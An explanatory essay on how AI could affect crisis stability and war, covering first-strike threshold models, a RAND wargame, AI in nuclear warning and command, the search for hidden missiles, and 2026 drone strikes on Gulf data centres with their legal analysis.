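The economist Thomas Schelling described how an unwanted war could start without a software error. An armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other will, and knowing that the other has the same fear makes shooting more likely. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could frighten each other into war this way, with a "multiplier" effect increasing a small initial chance of attack.

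Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, formalised the choice between striking and waiting. In the first section's version of the calculation, where peace costs nothing, striking first looks better once the estimated chance of an enemy strike, *p*, exceeds the cost of striking first (*a*, earlier F) divided by the cost of being struck first (*b*, earlier S):

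p > a / b.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". A low critical risk is dangerous because even an ambiguous warning might make an attack look rational.

| Situation | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of being struck first (*b*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Infrastructure that fails all at once | 60 | 300 | 20% |
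| Hardened infrastructure | 60 | 75 | 80% |

Schelling's multiplier explains why the difference between a 60% threshold and a 20% threshold matters. Suppose each country starts with a 10% fear of attack, then adds 60% of the fear it attributes to the other, since a frightened rival is more likely to strike. After one round of this reasoning, the fear rises from 10% to 16%, then to 19.6% and 21.8%, and eventually levels off at 25%. (This is much simpler than Schelling's own analysis.) Two countries with a threshold of 60% remain at peace, but two with a threshold of 20% go to war, even though both pairs started with the same 10% fear.

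### When everything fails at once

The middle row of the table could describe a country that has put its power, railways and ports under one central AI. If an enemy disables the AI, the country loses all three at once, along with much of its ability to move troops and retaliate.

That weakness also makes attacking A safer for B if A can't retaliate after losing its AI. B's expected loss from striking first might fall from 60 to 30, which would lower B's threshold from 60% to 30% even if nothing in B had changed. One country's fragile infrastructure can therefore make both countries quicker to attack.

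Ellsberg described a similar problem with a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have seriously threatened the Soviet Union if the United States struck first, but they would have been easy to destroy in a Soviet first strike. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and little more to fear if it struck first. An AI that can direct a large attack but depends on a single vulnerable site would give an adversary the same incentive to strike first.

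The 20% figure also assumes that striking first protects the attacker, which may not be true of cyberattacks. A country can bomb an airfield before the planes take off, but it can't easily destroy an intruder's access to its power grid, because the intruder may be able to use that access from any laptop. If A strikes first and B disables A's infrastructure anyway, A might lose 240 instead of 60. With *b* still at 300, the threshold is 80%, and A has good reason to wait. Fragile infrastructure is most likely to cause a war when the threat comes from a few targets that a first strike could destroy, or when the country would lose its own weapons by waiting.

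Hardening helps in both cases. Local controllers that work without the central AI, spare equipment and staff who can run the system by hand all limit the harm from an attack. Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) about forces that can survive an attack, which make false alarms less dangerous because their owner doesn't have to use them at the first warning.

But hardening can be slow. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build. They worry that AI could help an adversary find new weaknesses faster than the United States can make such changes. Utilities that keep their controllers for a decade face the same problem.

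### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives leaders only two options. Real leaders can also disperse their forces, disconnect their utilities, call the other side, or wait another day and decide again. That last option is valuable because new information may show that the alarm was false.

A country may also lose something by keeping the peace. If it expects to lose 20 by backing down in a crisis, the threshold in the first row falls from 60% to 50%, since the formula becomes (60 − 20) / (100 − 20). A government that is losing in negotiations therefore needs less evidence of an attack before it strikes.

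The formula doesn't show how to estimate *p*, and that estimate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and that for a given budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. AI advice could introduce further errors. An article for the Irregular Warfare Center describes hypothetical planners who see an AI find a pre-emptive strike optimal in six simulations out of ten and use that number to assess a real threat. That would be a mistake, because the share of simulations in which striking first works best is not the chance that the enemy is about to attack.

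The formula also assumes that everyone knows who attacked. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous doesn't fear retaliation, so it has less to lose by striking first. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

Historically, leaders seem to have been more reluctant to strike than the formula implies. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars since 1816 and found only three that began as pre-emptive attacks: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Leaders generally don't want to be blamed for starting a war, and this is easy to leave out of *a*. Ellsberg himself called the method at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

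### RAND's thinking machines

The best-known attempt to test these ideas with human players is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. It is set in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. The players represented these four countries, all of which have AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

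Junichi Fukuda summarised the moves for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation:

1. The United States launches a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI. It has little effect because the carrier isn't very modern.
2. Japan and the United States hold naval exercises with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watches.
3. On its AI's advice, China sends one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
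4. China begins a wider submarine campaign and sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States send aircraft to hunt the submarines. China shoots down unmanned ones, and the allies sink a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fires missiles at the allied fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw. China declares victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next. Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

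RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's summary, however, the clearest turning points were slower and depended on human judgment. An order that came from a machine confused the Americans, China may have considered unmanned targets a low-risk choice, and the allies decided to sink a crewed submarine. The summary is stronger evidence that machines can make an opponent harder to understand than that two automated systems can fight a war in seconds.

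Japan and the United States also mostly let people make the decisions and put machines in danger, while China relied more on machines for decisions but had people in its submarine. RAND considers the Chinese combination far more likely to escalate, because surprising decisions are more common and mistakes kill people. But the more cautious side lost the initiative and withdrew, which suggests that armed forces may not choose restraint voluntarily.

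RAND's players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. A commander who switches a ship's defences to automatic is telling the enemy that the ship will fire without waiting for a person to decide. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes an accident harder to stop.

RAND describes the study as exploratory, and one game can't show how often any of this would happen. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or accepted the loss of the aircraft. The designers also had to guess how the machines would behave, since neither China nor the United States had deployed such systems on a large scale. League and Dawson write that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because human games are expensive. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that much of the value of a game played once or twice comes from seeing how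 and why the players make their decisions. By that standard the RAND game was useful, because it showed one way confusion can build up, which planners can look for elsewhere. The games between language models have many more runs, but they leave out the human players, whose confusion mattered in the RAND game.

### The case that automation calms crises

Better information could make unwanted wars less likely. Countries sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses how more information could help them bargain instead. In the first section's example, B's officers saw their radar go dark and feared a missile attack. An AI that compared the outage with data from satellites and the power company might show within a minute that a substation had failed. The officers would then lower their estimate of *p*, and the crisis might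 end there. But the same sensors could make a first strike more effective by finding the other side's hidden forces, so the benefit depends partly on what the sensors can detect.

States may also tolerate unmanned losses more easily. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The RAND game partly supports this argument, because the allies tolerated the early losses of machines but the first human deaths changed the conflict.

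States may attack drones more often than crewed aircraft because they expect a mild response. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to fighting half the time and the loss of a drone only one time in twenty. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones then reduces the risk of fighting only if enemies shoot down the drones less than ten times as often.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, examines the related question of whether autonomous weapons encourage war, using a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that they could, by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefit of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also tested whether robotic weapons affected Russian public support for a military intervention and found no significant effect.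 This is some evidence against the idea that voters will support more wars if robots do the fighting, but it comes from one country and one scenario.

Automation can also give people more time to decide. If a ship's defences can stop a missile without waiting for orders, the captain doesn't have to fire first to survive. Faster analysis can do the same for leaders. If they have ten minutes to decide and software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to one, they have nine minutes to think instead of two. This helps only if they use the time to think. In Iran, American commanders used much of the time Maven saved to strike more targets.

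Cyberattacks may be less likely to provoke escalation than their speed suggests. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution told The Record that people first have to work out whether someone attacked them or something simply broke, which gives them emotional distance and room to choose more rationally. She also said cyber operations have stayed below the threshold of violent conflict. France's response to the freezer attacks fits this pattern, since its government investigated for weeks before threatening sanctions. A system that responded automatically within 10 seconds would remove this delay.

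Horowitz thinks both sides of the debate could be right at different times. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much and stop checking for errors. Later it may become more reliable than they believe, so they don't use it where it would make them safer. Horowitz also argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A country that fears losing everything in a first strike has an incentive both to attack early and to let machines retaliate without waiting for people, which connects the two routes to war. Hardening its forces and infrastructure would weaken both incentives.

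### The missing scenarios

In November 2026, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," Liao said.

Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American military officers, imagined a flash war that ends with a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific on 17 May 2024. In their story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Human leaders authorise the nuclear strikes, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused the war. The story is a useful warning against looking for the danger only in weapons that choose their own targets, but it is fiction.

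A scenario that engineers could test would have to name two real systems, list what each may do without approval, and give the time each step takes. Engineers could then run the two systems against each other in a simulation and see whether their responses escalate or die out. Each country knows these details only for its own systems and has good reasons to keep them secret, so even in a careful test, engineers would have to guess how the other country's system behaves.

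## What happens to nuclear deterrence when AI enters warning and command?

AI could make nuclear deterrence safer by helping officers recognise false warnings of attack. It could also make deterrence more dangerous if leaders believe warnings too readily or come to fear that an enemy can find their hidden missiles. AI is already entering the systems that inform launch decisions. No nuclear power has said it lets AI order a launch, and several have pledged to keep people in control of that decision.

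### From the satellite to the submarine

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of warning sensors, communication links and procedures that leaders use to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile within about a minute. Ground radars pick the missile up several minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Officers compare the reports and, if they think an attack is under way, bring the president into a conference call. Only the president can authorise a launch. The order then travels by several routes to missile crews, bombers and submarines. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide.

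AI has advanced further in warning than in the other stages. In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted new software for processing data from its warning satellites. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive of the contractor, who says the software uses AI "throughout the stack" and detects stealthier threats sooner. A more sensitive system will also raise more false alarms over fires, sunlit clouds and harmless rockets unless it gets better at telling them apart from missiles.

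*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Northrop Grumman project meant to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot the odd readings of a faulty sensor.

The Pentagon wants to combine many more sources. The Defense Innovation Unit's request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would merge radar, video, satellite images and classified reports and display the result within five seconds. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated system, or directly into an automated process. The request covers space and missile threats in general and doesn't mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile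 threats* (2026) links the demand for this software to a shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

In communications, the known use of AI is defensive. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the Pentagon is adopting AI for NC3 cybersecurity, though they think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to its other uses of AI. For planning, the main proposal is to have AI models simulate wars, such as the ones over Taiwan that Leo Keay described for RUSI.

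Decision-support software, which summarises the situation for leaders and suggests options, would bring AI closest to the launch decision. Agahi points out that a system may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat. A missile launched from a known test range on an announced date looks the same to an infrared sensor as any other missile launch.

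US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, discusses AI mostly in general terms. In August 2026 its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration alongside the modernisation of nuclear command, control and communications, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. In another speech that month, reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that AI could help adversaries speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation. Before taking the post, he had told senators that adding "non-traditional" sensors would make warnings more accurate. Those answers, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, also describe an awkward division of labour in which STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning system, but US Space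 Command runs the sensors and the software that fuses their data.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia inherited a partly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, and the head of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. China would then depend on its warning software far more than a country that planned to absorb the attack and retaliate later. Neither government has said how much AI its warning centres use.

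### A blackout that looks like an attack

On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers lost contact with its missile-warning radar in Greenland and with the air defence command in Colorado at the same moment. This might have been the start of an attack, so bomber crews prepared for take-off until a B-52 flying near the radar reported that it was still there. The telephone lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through one relay station, where a motor had overheated.

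Nuclear command, control and communications still depend partly on civilian systems. Bases use the public grid and switch to generators when it fails, and some military messages travel over commercial lines. The most important links have hardened backups, such as the E-6B aircraft that relay orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* describes a plan, announced in September 2026, to make bases more self-sufficient. According to documents that Fox News reviewed, major bases in the continental United States would have to run for at least 90 days without outside electricity, water, fuel or communications. That would keep a base working, but it wouldn't restore a failed telephone network outside the base.

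An enemy may have ordinary military reasons to attack systems that also serve nuclear forces. In the Department of War's *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026), the head of Space Command lists missile warning, navigation and global communications among the services that depend on satellites. A country that wanted to blind American forces in a conventional war might attack those satellites without any thought of nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this problem "entanglement".

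Official doctrine makes it more dangerous to mistake an accident for an attack. Under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might consider a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command and warning systems. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use after an attack on critical facilities if their loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Governments publish these warnings to deter attacks, but if a warning radar loses power by accident, the same doctrine gives officials a reason to treat the outage as the start of a nuclear war.

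Putting AI in charge of infrastructure could make accidents that look like attacks more common. Suppose two power stations that supply a warning network each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, both go down on one day in 10,000, so a double failure is good reason to suspect sabotage. If one AI runs both stations, and every failure is an AI fault that shuts down both, a double failure happens on one day in 100. It is then weak evidence of an attack, but officers will realise this only if they know that the stations share an AI.

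An attacker could also get into NC3 itself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. These were games, but they suggest that a hidden weakness in NC3 can tempt the side that knows about it to strike.

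### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose a detector checks for missiles once an hour. It catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or a little less than once a year.

In peacetime, let the chance that an attack is under way during any one check be one in a million. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

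About 99 alarms in 100 are false, because real attacks are so rare. Now suppose the alarm sounds in a crisis, when leaders already put the chance of an attack at 1%:

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%.

The detector hasn't changed, so the difference comes entirely from what the leaders believed before the alarm, and that belief may be wrong. If the true chance of an attack was one in 100,000, the alarm they consider 99% certain has only a 9% chance of being real.

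AI could improve the peacetime figure in several ways, with very different results:

| Equipment | Chance that a peacetime alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1% |
| One detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two independent detectors that both sound | 99% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 9% |

Adding a second, independent detector reduces false alarms far more than improving the first one. This is why the United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar. But most of the benefit disappears if the two share even a few errors. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data, a flaw in the model could produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other.

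The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would help officers notice when two alerts come from the same source. The confidence scores could be more troublesome, because a score of 99% might mean either that the detector catches 99% of attacks or that this particular alarm is 99% likely to be real. In peacetime, these two probabilities differ by a factor of about 100, and an officer with a few minutes to act could easily confuse them.

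AI can also influence what leaders believe before any alarm. The Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, which assessed the risk of an American first strike but did not control any missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and that its biased output contributed to a scare during a NATO exercise in November 1983. In the calculation above, a program that raises leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to 1% increases their confidence in an alarm more than any change to the detector in the table does.

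The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and nearly led US forces to board it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in the article, said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. Few details are public, but a false report of this kind could raise leaders' estimate of the danger just before a separate error in a warning sensor.

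### What Petrov added

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov decided it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov later gave his reasons for reporting the alarm as false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

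Reasons like these can greatly change the probability that an attack is real. Relations between the superpowers were very bad that month, so the calculation starts with the crisis figure of 99%, or odds of about 100 to 1 that the attack is real. If a fault is 50 times as likely as a real attack to produce a report of exactly five missiles, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the radars, which would detect 99% of attacks, then show nothing when the warheads should have come into view, the odds fall to about 1 to 50, or 2%.

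These numbers are invented, but the improvement comes entirely from knowing how a war would probably start and from waiting for the radars, not from a better satellite. But waiting uses up many of the minutes in which leaders could still launch.

An AI model trained on thousands of images of sunlit clouds might have recognised the reflection at once, and Petrov would not have had to guess. But the satellites were new, so there may have been few such images to train on, and there is no record of a real nuclear attack to train on either. If the warning system had been right for ten years, Petrov might also have been more inclined to believe it, as the earlier experiments on automation bias suggest.

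Human doubt can also be wrong. An officer who dismissed any report of five missiles would also dismiss a real attack by five missiles aimed at the country's leaders. Petrov is famous partly because his guess turned out to be correct. War might not have followed even if he had passed the warning on as genuine, since his superiors would also have had to consider that radar had detected no missiles.

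### The appeal of automatic retaliation

Leaders who are sure that their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. This was much of the appeal of Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in the 1980s. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it worked like this:

1. Someone had to switch the system on.
2. Sensors then looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
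3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

A Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter could have waited for the radars to confirm an alarm like the one in 1983. A false alarm would have passed without a launch, and the officer in the bunker could still have retaliated if the alarm was real.

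Perimeter's weak point is its test of whether communications are down. The 1961 relay failure shows that an ordinary fault can cut several lines at once. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident during such a failure, both of Perimeter's conditions would be met even though nobody had attacked. Replacing the officer with AI would have removed the last safeguard, though a limited one, since he would have been cut off underground, knowing little except that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that nobody in Moscow was answering.

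In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop its own automated response, arguing that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all specialists, including those optimistic about AI, oppose removing people from the decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States doesn't. One likely reason is that the United States relies more on missile submarines hidden at sea, which would survive an attack on Washington. The submarines would still need a valid order, but a successor to the president could send one from an airborne command post.

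### Are automated threats more convincing?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it in time. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way, because the computer would launch regardless of the consequences.

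Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The first involved 800 members of the public, the second about 1,060 more, and the third 117 members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The threat was vague at first, but participants then read that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Russia's leadership kept control of the decision, and in another an AI system would launch automatically. The MPs read both versions, in random order.

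| Measure | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| First public study: "strongly opposed" to crossing the line | 10.9% | 20% |
| MPs: estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| MPs: estimated risk of accidental nuclear use | 26.3% | 28.2% |

In the first public study, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and fear of an accidental launch by about 13. The second study used milder wording, omitting the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it.

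The MPs showed nearly the opposite pattern. They thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, but were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two untested explanations. MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with a computer, or they may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down. The effect was modest, though it appeared among the people whose opinions matter most, and it is far from proof that automating threats helps countries win crises.

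Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 54% supported crossing the line after the vague threat, compared with 45% after an explicit one. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country that made them, because they made the public more willing to increase military spending.

The experiments probably overstate what automation could achieve in a real crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find this very hard to confirm, since a few lines of software could secretly restore human control. A rival would therefore have reason to doubt a country's claim that it had automated its weapons. To convince the rival, the country might have to make the system hard to switch off, which would also make it hard to stop a launch set off by a false alarm.

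### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability mainly by hiding some of their missiles on submarines or mobile launch trucks. If AI could find them all, an enemy might hope to destroy them in a first strike.

The supply of surveillance data is growing quickly. China alone has more than 510 surveillance satellites, according to the Department of War, and AI can search their images far faster than people can. But a missile truck can move after a satellite spots it. Suppose an attacker launches a warhead as soon as the truck is spotted, and the warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys trucks within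 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 45 warheads to cover that area. If the warheads arrive in ten minutes, the attacker needs about five.

AI could reduce these numbers by following the truck continuously or by learning where its crew usually hides. The crew can respond by using tunnels, putting out decoys or moving under cloud, although radar satellites can see through cloud. The crew can also choose its route by rolling dice, so that a model has no habit to learn.

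Submarines are harder to find because light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater. Navies mainly listen for them, and AI can pick faint patterns out of the noise, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. It would also raise many false alarms. If a patrol area were divided into 100,000 patches of sea, with submarines in ten of them, a detector that is right 99% of the time would find nearly all ten but also flag about 1,000 empty patches. Navies can make detection harder with quieter submarines and with drones that imitate a submarine's sound.

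The attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher. If each of 100 launchers has a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, five survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is 0.6%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% raises the chance of destroying them all to only 37%. Missile defences could make an imperfect strike more tempting, since they might stop the few missiles left.

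Specialists disagree about how much AI will change nuclear deterrence. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND reported on workshops where some experts doubted that AI would be capable enough to matter, while others expected adversaries to hack or deceive it. Geist and Lohn warned that even AI that didn't work could undermine stability if a country believed it made its missiles vulnerable. A 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raised the same concern about perceptions.

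Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), is more sceptical that AI will make war transparent. It argues that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by planning decoys and false signals that mislead the enemy's sensors and models. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would soon end mutual deterrence, because it is so hard to find and destroy a whole arsenal at once. Vaddi and McGuire treat transparent oceans as a future possibility in their ChinaTalk discussion. Generous, Cook and Pruet are more worried, because submarines and warheads take so long to replace.

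The physical evidence favours the sceptics on submarines. Mobile missiles are more exposed, especially in a small country with few roads, and a small arsenal leaves less room for mistakes.

What happens to deterrence also affects the argument over AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that supporters of a race expect the winner to gain enough power to dominate every other country. Attempting this would be very risky if the losers still had submarines that the winner couldn't find. The paper also argues that racing would itself increase nuclear instability.

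An attacker might not need to find every missile if it could stop some from launching. American planners use "left of launch" for measures taken before a missile leaves the ground, such as disabling it through a cyberattack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI predictions of an enemy launch could encourage strikes on nuclear forces before anyone had decided to use them. Such a prediction is even harder to check than a missile warning, because there is no exhaust for satellites to detect and no missile in flight for radar to confirm.

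A country that fears such an attack can build more missiles, put them on higher alert or let junior officers launch them. It can also plan to launch on warning, as China appears to be doing. More missiles would make a disarming strike harder without shortening the time anyone has to decide. Launching on warning would give the country's leaders only a few minutes to judge whether a warning was real, as Petrov had to.

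## Would a state attack a rival's AI systems and data centres?

States at war will probably attack data centres that help an enemy fight, and Iran says it has already done so. A peacetime attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a permanent lead in AI has no clear precedent and would be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers.

A data centre houses thousands of computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies train large AI models in data centres and run most of them there. One data centre may therefore hold a power company's grid model, a bank's accounts and an army's intelligence software. An enemy that attacks the building to destroy the army's software may destroy all three.

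### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

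*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed. Cloud companies guard against such failures by dividing a region into separate zones, so customers can keep copies of their systems in more than one. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, so a customer with copies in two zones picked at random had a one-in-three chance of losing both. Separate zones work well against fires and power cuts, which seldom hit two zones on the same day, but they offer less protection against an enemy who can deliberately attack more than one.

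Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon and other American companies provide cloud computing to the Pentagon. Kahn reports that the US military used AWS to run Claude for some intelligence functions, but as of 9 March it was not publicly known whether the strikes had affected any military work. There is also no public evidence that these three buildings ran Claude for the military. The strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centres it associates with an enemy's military, but they provide little evidence about whether it would attack to slow a rival's AI research.

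Data centres are easy to damage from the air. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground, while much of the cooling equipment and many generators stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that an attacker who destroys enough chillers can take a whole site offline without hitting the computers. Chris McGuire, the former US official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences.

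### When a hospital and an army share a building

The laws of war have no separate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. A data centre becomes a military objective, and so a lawful target, if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. This can be true even if most of its users are civilians. A data centre that analyses drone video for an army would probably pass the test, while one that only hosts the army's recruiting website probably wouldn't. The test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but its main rules on targeting are widely accepted as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

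Attackers must do everything feasible to check a target's status before they strike. Taken literally, the explanation from Fars suggests that Iran instead struck a data centre to find out what it was for, though the wording may be a poor translation. Checking is unusually hard with cloud computing, because software can move to another building within minutes and satellite images don't show which computers are doing military work.

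Even when the target is lawful, the *proportionality* test prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. There is no formula for weighing one against the other, and lawyers judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known before the attack.

Suppose a data centre analyses an army's drone video, stores the records of ten hospitals and runs the software that controls a city's water pumps. A missile strike at night would kill perhaps five technicians, but another 50 people might die over the following week if doctors lost their records and the city lost its water supply. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many states hold that an attacker must count such indirect deaths if they are foreseeable, although lawyers disagree about how indirect a death can be and still count.

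The military advantage depends on the army's backups. If the army can move its video analysis to another site within an hour, the attacker gains only an hour, and 55 expected deaths would very likely be excessive. The attacker has a much stronger case if there is no other site and the army would lose its drones' video for a week during an invasion. Armies can usually afford better backups than hospitals, so an attack on a shared data centre may well disrupt the hospitals for longer than the army.

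Attackers must also choose the method that does the least harm to civilians among those that offer a similar advantage. If hackers could disable only the army's software, for instance, commanders would have to consider that before using a missile. The defending government also has a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, which is hard to reconcile with running a targeting system on the same computers that a hospital uses.

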